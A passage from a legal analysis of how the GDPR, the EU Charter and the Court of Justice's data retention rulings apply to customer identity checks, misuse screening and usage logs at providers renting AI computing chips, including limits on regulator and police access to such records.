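The number of customers wrongly flagged also matters. If the screening wrongly flags 5% of innocent customers, it would flag about 20 of the 400, few enough for an employee to check before anyone loses access. Among 100,000 customers, it would wrongly flag about 5,000, many of them individuals. If software alone then suspended their accounts, the provider would also have to comply with Article 22, which in principle prohibits purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person.

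The final guidelines make the balancing test somewhat easier for a careful provider to pass. The 2024 draft did not let controllers count safeguards that the GDPR already required of them. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reports that the final version takes those safeguards into account, along with the benefits of the processing. He thinks it is still unclear how far an authority may replace a controller's reasonable assessment with its own.

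No court has ruled on screening of this kind, but a court would probably allow it if the provider limited it to large renters and had a person review each alert. The nearest parallel is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets platforms investigate illegal content on their own initiative. EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to its consultation on the DSA guidelines welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for such investigations.

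#### Logging every job in case a regulator asks

Suppose the provider logs the account, IP address, time and number of chips for every job, and keeps the log in case a regulator or the police want it one day. No law requires it to do so.

The answer here is much clearer because the Court considered almost the same argument in *Meta*. Meta claimed a legitimate interest in sharing information with law enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crimes. The Court held that this could not, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a private company whose activity is economic and commercial, because it is unrelated to that activity. A company may process data for that aim if a legal obligation requires it. The EDPB's draft applies the same reasoning to companies that collect data preventively and systematically so they can supply it to the police.

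The interest in keeping a log for a request that may never come is also speculative. The EDPB's draft describes a newspaper that keeps a database of former subscribers in case it launches a new magazine, although it has no plans for one. The newspaper's interest is not a present one, and the log has the same problem.

The provider might argue instead that it keeps the log for future victims of AI misuse, who would want to know whom to sue. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), the Court accepted that someone whose property has been damaged has a legitimate interest in learning who damaged it. A Latvian trolleybus company wanted the name of a taxi passenger who had opened a door into one of its vehicles. Because the damage had already happened and the company asked about only one person, the case offers little support for recording everyone before any damage occurs.

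A provider may still report a crime it happens to discover. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a company that suffers a cyberattack and passes the attackers' IP addresses to the police, which legitimate interests can justify in a specific case. A provider may also keep some logs for its own billing and security, for as long as those purposes require. But it cannot rely on legitimate interests to build a complete archive for the authorities. An industry code in which cloud companies promised to keep such archives would therefore need a supporting law in Europe.

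### What changes with the choice of ground

The provider must tell people which legal ground it relies on. If that ground is legitimate interests, it must also name the specific interest, and under *Meta* it cannot use the ground without doing so. When the data come from someone else, such as a company supplying its directors' details, the GDPR waives the notice if EU or national law expressly requires the provider to obtain the data and protects the people concerned. A law meant to use that exemption must therefore include the protection.

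The choice of lawful basis matters most for the right to object. Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on public task or legitimate interests, for reasons relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Suppose the student researches defences against malware and the provider's screening keeps flagging her. If she objects, the provider would need a reason something like protecting its systems from serious and immediate harm, according to the EDPB's draft. It could not simply repeat that its original assessment was sound.

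| Ground | What it can cover | Right to object under Article 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Optional checks that customers can refuse and still rent chips | No, but they can withdraw consent |
| Contract | Billing an individual customer | No |
| Legal obligation | Checks and logs that EU or national law requires | No |
| Public task | The regulator's use of the records it receives | Yes |
| Legitimate interests | The provider's own security and misuse checks; contact details of a company's staff | Yes |

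Under a mandatory rule, then, the student could not object to the provider's log, or have it erased while the law required the provider to keep it. This helps the regulator, because a log with gaps wherever someone objected would be a poor enforcement tool. But it also means that nobody can escape the rule by pointing to special circumstances, so the law itself has to contain the exceptions and safeguards. The student could still object to the regulator's use of its copy, unless legislation validly restricted that right.

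### Biometric identity checks

In many online identity checks, the customer photographs a passport and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The measurements that the software extracts are biometric data. Article 9 GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone uniquely as a special category, like data about health or religion, and prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. A photograph is not biometric data until such software processes it, so this part of Article 9 does not apply when a provider's employee compares the two pictures by eye.

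To scan customers' faces for identification, the provider needs both a ground in Article 6 and an exception in Article 9(2). Legal obligations and legitimate interests are grounds under Article 6, but Article 9(2) has no general exception for either. Two exceptions could realistically apply to compute KYC. One is explicit consent, which requires a real alternative for customers who refuse the scan, such as showing their passport to an employee on a video call. The other requires a law that serves a substantial public interest, is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific safeguards. Part (a) of the draft rule only requires the provider to "verify the identity" of its customers. It cannot authorise compulsory face scans because it does not mention biometrics or safeguards.

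Special categories of data can also enter a customer file by accident. In *Meta*, the Court held that data fall under Article 9 if they reveal sensitive information, whether or not the company was looking for it. The Court applied this broadly to browsing data, since a visit to a dating site, for example, may reveal a person's sexual orientation. If a provider collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at collection, Article 9 covers the whole set. Cloud companies that hold browsing cookies would do well to keep them out of the KYC file. Under Article 10, a provider may check directors for criminal convictions only if EU or national law authorises this with appropriate safeguards or an official authority controls the processing.

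### Why a lawful basis is not enough

If a parliament adopted the draft rule with a clearly stated purpose, a provider could rely on legal obligation as its lawful basis, and the regulator could rely on public task. Neither basis would show that the rule was proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court annulled a directive that placed a clear legal duty on telecoms companies to keep records, because the duty itself breached the Charter.

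The same problem arises within the GDPR itself, because under Article 6(3) a legal obligation is a lawful basis only if the law that imposes it is proportionate. If a court finds a compute rule disproportionate, the provider loses its lawful basis for keeping the records the rule required. It could then keep only what it needs for another purpose, such as collecting an unpaid bill or completing a security investigation already under way.

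## The Court of Justice's rulings on blanket data retention

Between 2014 and 2024, the Court of Justice issued seven main judgments on laws that make companies keep records about all their customers in case the authorities need them later. *Digital Rights Ireland* was the first. The Court calls this practice general and indiscriminate retention, and it is also known as blanket retention. The judgments concern telephone and internet records, though one also covers companies that host other people's data. The Court generally does not allow states to order blanket retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. It allows several exceptions, one of which it widened in 2024.

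### The directive that fell in 2014

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telephone and internet companies across the EU to keep records of their customers' communications for 6 to 24 months. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and with what equipment, and where a mobile phone had been at the time, but not what people had said or written. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the rules as an affected customer because it owned a mobile phone. More than 11,000 people joined a parallel case in Austria.

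In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court began by observing that such records, taken together, "may allow very precise conclusions to be drawn concerning the private lives" of customers, including their daily habits, movements and social contacts. For example, if a woman's phone connects to the same mast every night, that suggests roughly where she lives. If she calls a cancer ward and then her sister, someone with the records could guess what the calls were about without hearing them.

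The Court held that keeping the records interfered with privacy in itself, whether or not the information was sensitive or anyone had suffered as a result. Access by the authorities was a further interference. The Court added that people are likely to feel under constant surveillance when companies keep their data and the authorities use it without telling them.

An interference can still be lawful if it meets the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. The directive met several of them. Fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim, and the Court accepted that the records were a valuable tool for investigators. The directive also left the essence of both rights intact, because it excluded the content of communications and required some data security. It failed because it went further than was strictly necessary:

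- It covered practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime, and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy.
- It set no objective limits on who could see the data and for which offences, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
- It set the same minimum of six months for every kind of data, and gave no criteria for choosing a period between 6 and 24 months.
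- It let companies take cost into account when they chose their security measures, did not ensure that they destroyed the data at the end, and did not require them to store the data in the EU.

The Court declared the directive invalid but did not say which of these defects would have been enough on its own to invalidate it, so governments could still argue that blanket retention was acceptable if national law strictly controlled access.

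### National laws from 2016 to 2022

After the Court struck down the Data Retention Directive, Sweden still required companies to store all their customers' traffic and location data for six months, and Britain passed a new law that let a minister order storage for up to twelve months. The telecoms company Tele2 stopped storing the data in Sweden, and the politician Tom Watson was among those who sued in Britain. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court assessed both laws under the exceptions in Article 15(1) of the e-Privacy Directive, read together with the Charter. It held that blanket retention of traffic and location data to fight crime exceeds what is strictly necessary, but that a state could order retention targeted at people or places with some link to serious crime.

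Governments then justified such laws on grounds of national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. The Court ruled on this argument in two judgments on 6 October 2020. According to the Court's press release, the laws in these cases required companies either to forward traffic and location data to a public authority or to retain such data on everybody. In *Privacy International*, the Court held that EU law applies when a state makes private companies handle data for national security, and that Britain could not order companies to give everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies.

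The other judgment, *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), usually called *La Quadrature du Net I*, concerned French and Belgian laws that required data retention for a year. The Court confirmed the ban on blanket retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, but allowed it during a serious threat to national security. It set more lenient rules for IP addresses and for civil identity data, which identifies customers without revealing what they did. It also barred national courts from keeping an unlawful retention law in force while the legislature repaired it.

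Ireland also had blanket retention, and a man convicted of murder there challenged the law under which the police had obtained his phone records. In *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the Court rejected the argument, left open by *Digital Rights Ireland*, that strict rules on access could make blanket retention lawful. Retention and access are separate interferences, and each needs its own justification, so rules on access cannot limit or remedy the harm of retaining everyone's data. The mere existence of such a large store also creates a risk of abuse and unlawful access.

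Ireland and France argued that only blanket retention works against serious crime. The Court answered that the police have many means of investigation and that effectiveness does not depend on any single one. It also adopted a point from Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona's Opinion (2021) in a German case then pending, that the difficulty of defining targeted retention does not entitle states to retain everything. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a non-binding solution before the judges decide.

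The Court decided the German case, *SpaceNet*, five months later. Two telecoms companies had challenged a law much narrower than the 2006 directive. It required them to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, left out email and visited websites, and strictly regulated security and access. The Court still found the law unlawful because it covered nearly everybody, and even a few weeks of data can allow precise conclusions about a person's life. A short storage period is therefore necessary but does not make a blanket duty lawful.

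### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

The IP address at the source of a connection is less revealing than most traffic data because it does not by itself show whom the person contacted. But it can reveal a person's browsing when combined with records from websites, so in 2020 the Court treated blanket retention of IP addresses as a serious interference. The Court still allowed such retention to fight serious crime, partly because an IP address may be the only lead when someone commits an offence online, such as sharing images of child abuse.

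*La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), or *La Quadrature du Net II*, concerned a much less serious offence, the illegal sharing of films and music. Copyright organisations collected IP addresses from file-sharing networks, and a French authority asked internet companies for the users' names. The authority then sent warnings and could refer repeat cases to a prosecutor. Under the 2020 ruling, this offence did not seem serious enough to justify blanket retention of IP addresses.

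The Court held that retaining IP addresses is not a serious interference if the law requires companies to store them in a way that rules out precise conclusions about private lives. A state may then order retention to fight ordinary crime as well as serious crime. As EDRi explains in *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, companies must keep IP addresses, civil identity data and other traffic and location data in watertight separation. They may link an IP address to a name to identify a suspect, but only by a technical process that does not undermine the separation. A public authority other than the one seeking the data must also check the system regularly.

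### What a state may order companies to keep

The Court weighs the seriousness of the interference against the importance of its aim. Only fighting serious crime, preventing serious threats to public security or protecting national security can justify a serious interference, while fighting ordinary crime can justify only a minor one. The table shows the resulting scale for telecoms and internet access records.

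| Type of data | Permitted objective | Permitted form | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | National security | General | Genuine threat that is present or foreseeable; limited period; review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Targeted | Objective and non-discriminatory criteria; limited period |
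| Traffic and location data the company already holds | Serious crime, national security | Quick freeze | Order by a competent authority for a specified period; effective judicial review |
| Traffic and location data | Ordinary crime | No compulsory retention | Not applicable |
| Source IP addresses | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | General | Limited period; strict conditions on use |
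| Source IP addresses in watertight separation from other data | Ordinary crime | General | Storage that rules out precise conclusions about private lives; limited period; regular outside checks |
| Civil identity data | Ordinary or serious crime, public security, national security | General | No specific time limit set by the Court |

In every case, the law must also set clear and precise rules and protect people effectively against abuse. A "limited period" means no longer than strictly necessary, though authorities may extend national security orders and targeted retention if the need continues.

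The Court treats civil identity data most leniently. In *G.D.*, it said that EU law does not prevent a state from requiring shops that sell prepaid SIM cards to check buyers' official identity documents, record their identities and give the authorities access to this information where necessary. This is the closest the Court has come to ruling on know-your-customer (KYC) checks for a technical service.

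### When national security is at stake

National security is the only aim for which the Court allows blanket retention of traffic and location data, and it requires all of the following:

1. The state must have solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
2. The order to retain data must last no longer than strictly necessary. The authorities may extend it if the threat persists.
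3. A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the order effectively. It must check that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the conditions and safeguards.

Blanket retention is ordinarily unlawful because most customers have no link to the aim it serves. In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court reasoned that a serious threat to national security can itself establish that link.

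The Court defines threats to national security narrowly, as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. At the hearing in *G.D.*, the European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime in the same way. The Court refused because crime is a permanent, general risk, whereas a threat to national security must rest on "sufficiently concrete circumstances". By analogy, evidence of a planned AI-assisted attack on the power grid might qualify, while a general fear that somebody will misuse AI probably would not.

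Similar limits apply to real-time surveillance. A state may require companies to run automated analysis on everyone's traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security. It may collect such data in real time only about people it has a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, and a court or independent body must normally approve the collection in advance.

The exception can become permanent in practice. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Mildebrath and González Vidal, describes the scholar Landerer's argument that France is exploiting the exception. French prosecutors have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, and the country's highest administrative and criminal courts have accepted the resulting blanket retention. It is disputed whether this complies with the Court's rulings, which allow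 extensions but require that retention be the exception.

Member states would prefer to exempt data retention for national security from EU law altogether. Changing the e-Privacy Directive or the GDPR might achieve part of this, but the European Court of Human Rights could still review the retention laws. Some scholars quoted by Mildebrath and González Vidal also think the Charter would still apply if retention duties restricted the EU freedom to provide services across borders, though others disagree.

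### Targeted retention and quick freeze

Targeted retention does not require a named suspect. In *G.D.*, the Court said a state might select, for example, people under investigation or people with earlier convictions for serious crimes who are likely to reoffend. A state may also choose areas with high average crime rates, or places such as airports, ports and railway stations, even without signs of a particular crime there. It can use other objective criteria as long as they create at least an indirect link with serious crime and do not reinstate blanket retention.

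Governments have struggled to apply the Court's rulings. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that member states fear gaps in investigations, technical difficulties and constitutional problems. Some national authorities call their systems "targeted" merely because they limit the storage period, which does not meet the Court's standard. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, considers that the supposedly targeted laws in Belgium and Denmark amount to blanket retention. Some members of an expert group set up by the Commission would keep retention broad and restrict access to the data instead. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, objects that this contradicts the case law, and *G.D.* clearly supports the objection.

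Under quick freeze, which the Court calls expedited retention, companies delete data on their normal schedule until an authority orders them to preserve particular records. The authority can issue the order at the first stage of an investigation, and the order can cover people who are not suspects, such as a victim and the victim's contacts. A legislature can combine quick freeze with targeted retention and with general retention of IP addresses and civil identity data.

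An order to freeze data cannot recover what a company has already deleted. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, say that traffic data have often been deleted before investigators ask for them. How serious this is depends on what a company keeps for its own purposes. A cloud provider may keep billing records much longer than a telecoms company keeps connection records.

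### The holding on hosting providers

Most of the case law rests on the e-Privacy Directive, which probably does not cover a company that only rents out chips. The strongest basis for applying these rulings to such a company is a lesser-known part of *La Quadrature du Net I*, in which the Court extended the ban on blanket retention to services governed by the GDPR.

French law required hosting providers, which store information for their customers, to keep data that could identify anyone who had helped create content on their services. A 2011 decree required hosts to keep, for one year, a record of the connection used, the kind of operation, its date and time, and the user's identifier, along with any names, addresses and payment details they collected. France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the e-Commerce Directive, which contains rules on the liability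 of hosts, allowed this.

The Court found that the e-Commerce Directive does not govern data protection for online services, which falls under either the e-Privacy Directive or the GDPR, depending on the service. The e-Privacy Directive covers services that mainly carry signals over a network, such as internet access. If a host does not provide such a service, the GDPR applies.

The Court then considered Article 23 GDPR, which allows EU or national law to restrict people's rights under the regulation for aims such as national security and fighting crime. Such laws may also restrict the principles in Article 5, so far as they correspond to those rights. Any restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These conditions closely resemble those in Article 52(1) of the Charter, under which the Court had already rejected blanket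 retention by telecoms companies. The Court therefore applied its findings on telecoms to Article 23, with the necessary adjustments. It concluded that the article, read with the Charter, precludes national laws that require hosting providers to retain "generally and indiscriminately, inter alia, personal data relating to those services".

The ban on blanket data retention rests on the Charter's protection of private life, personal data and freedom of expression, not on a special secrecy rule for telephone calls. That protection applies to other industries as well, which weakens the argument that a compute rule can safely require record-keeping as long as it avoids telecoms law.

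The holding leaves room for argument, however. The Court dealt with hosting briefly and did not examine what a host's records reveal about people. Its ruling on hosts also does not list the exceptions for national security, IP addresses and civil identity data. One can infer that these exceptions should still be available, because the Court carried over its reasoning as a whole and it would be odd if a hosting company had stronger protection against retention duties than a telephone company.

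Whether renting out chips counts as hosting is also uncertain. The preamble to the Digital Services Act names cloud computing as an example of hosting, but the legal definition refers to storing information that a customer provides. Storing a customer's training data and finished models fits that definition well, while supplying only processing power fits less clearly. A court could decline to call a provider of processing power alone a host and still reach the same result, since Article 23 and the Charter are not limited to hosts.

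The French rules were national law, but the same reasoning would apply to an EU regulation on compute, since the Charter also binds the EU legislature.

### How far the 2024 ruling extends

Lawyers disagree about whether *La Quadrature du Net II* was a turning point. Some of those cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal see a reversal of doctrine, while others see a refinement of the earlier cases or a ruling confined to its facts. Maurer and Tuchtfeld argue that the Court gave too little attention to less intrusive alternatives, and that legislators should use the judgment as a blueprint only with care, if at all. Rojszczak thinks the Court underestimated how easily authorities can combine data. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, supports the judgment and says quick freeze is not a workable substitute for retaining IP addresses.

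The Court kept its earlier rule, so retaining IP addresses without the required separation is still a serious interference. But it accepted that the way a company stores data can make an interference less serious, and that reasoning is not obviously limited to IP addresses.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar would extend it to all traffic and location data. His Opinion of 3 September 2026 in Case C-661/24, *Académie Fiscale*, concerns a 2022 Belgian law. That law replaced one that Belgium's Constitutional Court had partly annulled after *La Quadrature du Net I*. Among other things, the new law requires telecoms companies to keep data to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and breaches of network security. MLex (2026) gives the retention period as 12 months.

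According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar considers that a state could order blanket retention of traffic and location data for any of the purposes in the e-Privacy Directive, subject to strict conditions. Throughout the retention period, companies would have to keep the different categories of data in "genuinely watertight separation" and prevent their combined use, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. The retention would also have to be limited to what is strictly necessary.

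The Belgian law fails Szpunar's test because it covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation. In some circumstances, it also lets companies decide which data they consider necessary and extend the storage period themselves, which makes the rules too vague. Szpunar added that Belgian courts could not keep the unlawful provisions in force for a transitional period.

If the Court follows the Advocate General, legislators will have to pay much more attention to how companies store data. The law firm Matheson notes in *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* that Ireland's 2022 law requires appropriate security and limits access but does not expressly require companies to separate the categories of data. At the same time, states could retain data to fight ordinary crime in a way the Court has so far ruled out.

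Separation seems less convincing for location data than for IP addresses. A list of where a phone spent each night can point to someone's home even if the name is stored elsewhere. González Vidal and Mildebrath report in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that the European Data Protection Board had already argued, before Szpunar gave his Opinion, that the reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net II* cannot justify wider retention of other revealing data, such as traffic and location data.

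The judges began deliberating when Szpunar delivered the Opinion, and the case still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. Until they rule, a legislator who relies on watertight separation for data other than IP addresses has only the non-binding Opinion as support.

### Evidence on whether retention works

A retention duty must be necessary, so it should matter whether it helps to solve or prevent crimes. Governments have struggled to show that it does. For a study that the European Commission ordered in 2020, police and prosecutors could not provide reliable figures on how many cases had depended on retained data, although some described indirect benefits in interviews.

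Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 academic study as the first on how data retention affects crime rates. It covers 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and finds that overall crime fell significantly after a state introduced retention. The effect appeared after at least a year and grew over time. It seems to have come from people being deterred by the belief that they were being watched, rather than from more arrests and prosecutions.

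The finding supports the case for retention but raises a legal difficulty, because the feeling of being watched is one of the harms the Court identified in *Digital Rights Ireland*. That feeling may deter a journalist's source as well as a burglar. The study also concerns telecoms records and crime in general, so it offers little guidance on whether usage logs would deter someone from misusing AI chips.

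In the Commission's 2011 evaluation, about 70% of the data police requested were no more than three months old at the first request, and about 90% were no more than six months old. These figures support short storage periods, but some authorities want data kept longer for cases of fraud, cybercrime and child abuse images, which they often discover late.

The European courts have not required statistics to accept that data retention is useful. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged the lack of empirical data but had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance to law enforcement. The Court of Justice likewise accepted in 2014 that retention was useful. The legal argument is mostly about whether a less intrusive measure would suffice, and that question is harder to answer for a legislator who cannot say how often the records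 are needed.

### The planned EU retention law

Since 2014, the EU has had no common retention law, and national rules vary widely. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, Italy in effect keeps traffic data for six years for organised crime and terrorism cases, while Austria and Slovenia have no general retention duty. Germany has not enforced its duty to retain traffic data since court rulings went against it. Its government now proposes a three-month retention period for source IP addresses and some port numbers, which help to distinguish customers who share an address. The bill was still before the Bundestag on 16 November 2026, when the German Pirate Party called for its rejection in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026).

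The Commission is considering a new EU law on data retention. The expert group it set up in 2023 recommended common rules, and the Commission later held a public consultation and began an impact assessment. It planned to finish the assessment in early 2026 and possibly propose a law by the end of June. González Vidal and Mildebrath found that the assessment was still unpublished and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission appears not to have made a proposal by early December.

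Most member states support common data retention rules in principle but disagree on the details. Many favour storage for about a year and consider targeted retention insufficient. Some want the law to go beyond the Court's existing rulings and reassess what is necessary given new technology and crime patterns. Digital rights groups oppose a new retention law and want the Commission to take action against states that ignore the case law.

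It is undecided whether the law would cover cloud and hosting companies. The debate has centred on communications services, and the 15 states that answered a survey in 2025 wanted to include services that run over the internet, such as messaging apps. The European Data Protection Board cautioned against duties for all current and future data handlers, which could amount to mass surveillance. A scope that broad would include cloud companies. Microsoft asked the Commission to limit any duty to basic subscriber information and traffic data that companies already hold. It also suggested exemptions for smaller firms and for companies that serve other businesses, where the duties would be disproportionate. The second exemption could exclude much of the AI chip market.

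## Purpose limitation and access by authorities

Even if a provider may lawfully keep compute records, the legislator must still decide who may access them and for what purpose. Article 5(1)(b) GDPR requires personal data to be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits later uses incompatible with those purposes. *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024) quotes an Advocate General who described a sufficiently precise purpose as a "fundamental guarantee in terms of predictability and legal certainty".

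### Stating the purpose

A legislator could define the purpose of a compute register as "AI safety" or as "to detect training runs above 10²⁵ operations whose developer has not notified the regulator".

If the stated purpose is AI safety, almost any record could serve it. An engineer's home IP address might one day expose a spy, and a student's use of one chip for an afternoon might turn out to be the start of something dangerous. A court therefore cannot test whether the provider needs a particular data field, and almost any authority could argue that its work contributes to that purpose.

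The second purpose is much easier to test. The regulator has to estimate how many operations each customer ran and compare the large customers with the developers that have notified. It needs the customer's name, the number of chips, the hours and perhaps the utilisation. Owners' names may help if a developer splits a training run among several companies. Engineers' IP addresses add little. A student who uses one chip for four hours, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Reaching the threshold would take about 700,000 such sessions, so this purpose gives the regulator hardly any reason to know who she is.

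The purpose also determines who may see the register. Officials who compare totals with notifications need access to it, but a detective or tax inspector does not and would have to have a separate legal justification to use it.

A narrow purpose restricts how the regulator can later use the records. Searching them for signs that someone is using a finished model for cyberattacks, for example, would be a different purpose and might require different data. A legislator who wants both purposes has to write both into the law and justify the records for each. Adding "and related purposes" would make the purpose vague again. The GDPR does not treat statistical use as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards, so the regulator could publish total AI computing capacity without a second purpose.

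### When a new use is compatible

Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider, among other things, before it uses data for a new purpose:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

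For example, a provider might want to use its mandatory usage log to trace a customer who paid with a stolen card. This is probably compatible with the log's original purpose if the provider looks only at the suspicious account, since customers expect it to investigate fraud on its own machines. Selling a chip manufacturer a list of the engineers who run the largest jobs is probably incompatible, because the law required the provider to record them and they had no reason to expect their data to be used for marketing.

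A new use does not have to pass this test if the person consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. That law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the aims in Article 23(1), which include security, fighting crime and important economic interests such as taxation. Under Article 23(2), it must also contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as the purpose, the types of data, the storage period and safeguards against abuse. A statute that merely allowed "any public authority" to consult the compute register would not meet these conditions.

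Mikiver and Siitam report that scholars disagree about whether states' power to authorise incompatible uses comes from Article 6(4) or from other provisions. In a 2022 case about a Latvian tax office, the Court relied on Article 23 and did not discuss Article 6(4). A drafter can avoid the dispute by naming the new use and the authority that may make it, and showing that the use is proportionate to an aim in Article 23.

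### The Latvian tax office's open-ended request

The Latvian case *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (C-175/20) is the closest the Court has come to ruling on a regulator that wants a regular supply of customer data from a private company. The company ran a classified advertising website, where people selling a car gave details such as their name, telephone number, and the car's chassis number and price (Barbey 2022, *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*). In August 2018, the tax office asked the company to restore the office's access to the chassis numbers and to supply information on all passenger car advertisements since 14 July (Horten, *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*). If the company could not provide access, it was to send the data every month, with no end date.

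The Court held that the GDPR applied to both the company and the tax office. Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022) sets out the conditions for a valid request. Unless a law prescribes the transfer in detail, the authority must state in the request its specific purpose for seeking the data. It may not make general and indiscriminate requests for data it does not need for that purpose. It must also prove that it has limited the amount of data and the period covered as far as possible. The Court left it to the Latvian judges to decide whether the tax office's request met those conditions.

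The judgment is less strict than the rulings on telephone records. Mikiver and Siitam conclude that a fairly general law may be enough if the authority gives adequate reasons in each request, and that the Court did not rule out collection without an end date. But the Court was asked only about obtaining the data, not about how the tax office could use them afterwards. Mikiver and Siitam argue that screening a large data set to find possible offenders needs its own detailed legislation, because it intrudes on many people who have done nothing wrong. An AI regulator that used software to search everyone's usage logs for suspicious patterns would face the same objection.

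*CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* (Wahl, 2022) treats the ruling as relevant to requests from public authorities in general. If so, it affects cloud providers directly. Eubelius warns that a company may be liable if it hands over personal data in response to an unlawful request, so a provider should check the request's stated purpose and scope before replying.

### Data kept for a more serious aim

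The Court applies a stricter form of purpose limitation to data that telecoms companies keep under a retention law. In principle, authorities may obtain the data only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. In *G.D.*, the Court held that police may not obtain traffic and location data to investigate even serious crime if companies kept those data on everybody because of a threat to national security. Otherwise, states could use the national security exception to get around the ban on blanket retention.

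Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a French procedure that appears to let investigators freeze data retained for national security and then use them in criminal cases. A French Senate committee pointed out the legal uncertainty in 2023.

*Lietuvos Respublikos generalinė prokuratūra* (C-162/22, 2023) extended the principle to data that an authority already holds. The Lithuanian prosecution service dismissed a prosecutor for passing information about an investigation to the suspect and his lawyer. Part of the evidence against the prosecutor was telephone data that companies had to retain to help fight serious crime. The Court held that authorities could not reuse such data to investigate corruption-related misconduct, because disciplining an official is a less important aim than fighting serious crime. The Czech and Irish governments suggested that corruption among officials might affect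 public security, but the Lithuanian court had not mentioned any serious threat of that kind.

The ruling does not cover everything in a police file. The prosecution service also had calls intercepted under court orders that did not rely on the retention law, and the Lithuanian court had no doubts about using them. Lexxion describes a case in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted the reuse of intercepted material in disciplinary proceedings against a police officer. That decision is compatible with the Court of Justice's ruling, which concerned data that existed only because the state had ordered companies to record everyone.

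A compute log kept to fight serious crime would resemble the Lithuanian telephone data. By analogy, a public university could not obtain the log to discipline a student for mining cryptocurrency on the university's account, and an AI regulator could not use it to fine a company for late paperwork. If the legislator wants to use the log for routine regulation, it has to justify the log for that purpose from the start, and that purpose justifies much less intrusion.

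### What the police must show

*Prokuratuur* (C-746/18, 2021) concerned an Estonian woman sentenced to two years in prison for thefts, using someone else's bank card and violence against people involved in court proceedings. Some of the stolen goods were worth as little as €3. The prosecutor's office had authorised investigators to obtain her telephone data, including one period of almost a year. The Court held that only fighting serious crime or preventing serious threats to public security can justify access to traffic or location data that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. This applies even if the police ask for only a few days of data, since nobody can know how revealing the data are until the police have read them.

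The Court also held that the prosecutor's office could not approve such requests, because it directed the investigation and later brought the charges. A court or an independent administrative body must decide, on the basis of a reasoned request, before the police see any data. In urgent cases the review may come shortly after access, but otherwise a later court hearing cannot replace prior review. In *G.D.*, Ireland relied on a specialised police unit that examined requests separately from the investigators. The Court rejected this too, because the unit was still part of the police.

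In criminal cases, the police can generally obtain data only on people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. When terrorism threatens vital interests such as national security, the Court also allows the authorities to obtain other people's data if objective evidence suggests that the data would help in that specific case.

The law must also define which crimes are serious enough to justify access. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some member states set a minimum sentence, some list offences, and Poland has no such threshold. In a 2024 case about the theft of two mobile phones (C-178/22), the Court considered an Italian law that allowed access for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. States may set such a threshold, but the reviewing judge must be able to refuse or restrict access, as Agence Europe reported in *Judges must be entitled to refuse or restrict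 access to telephone records*. The judge can refuse a request when the offence meets the legal definition but is manifestly not serious.

Finally, once notification can no longer harm the investigation, the authorities must tell people that their data were obtained. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* explains this condition, which comes from *Tele2*. For a usage log, it should mean notifying the engineer whose logins the police examined as well as her employer, since the data concern her.

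National law mostly determines whether a court may use evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. But under *Prokuratuur*, judges must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a field the judges do not know, and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on their findings. Chip telemetry could easily meet the last two conditions.

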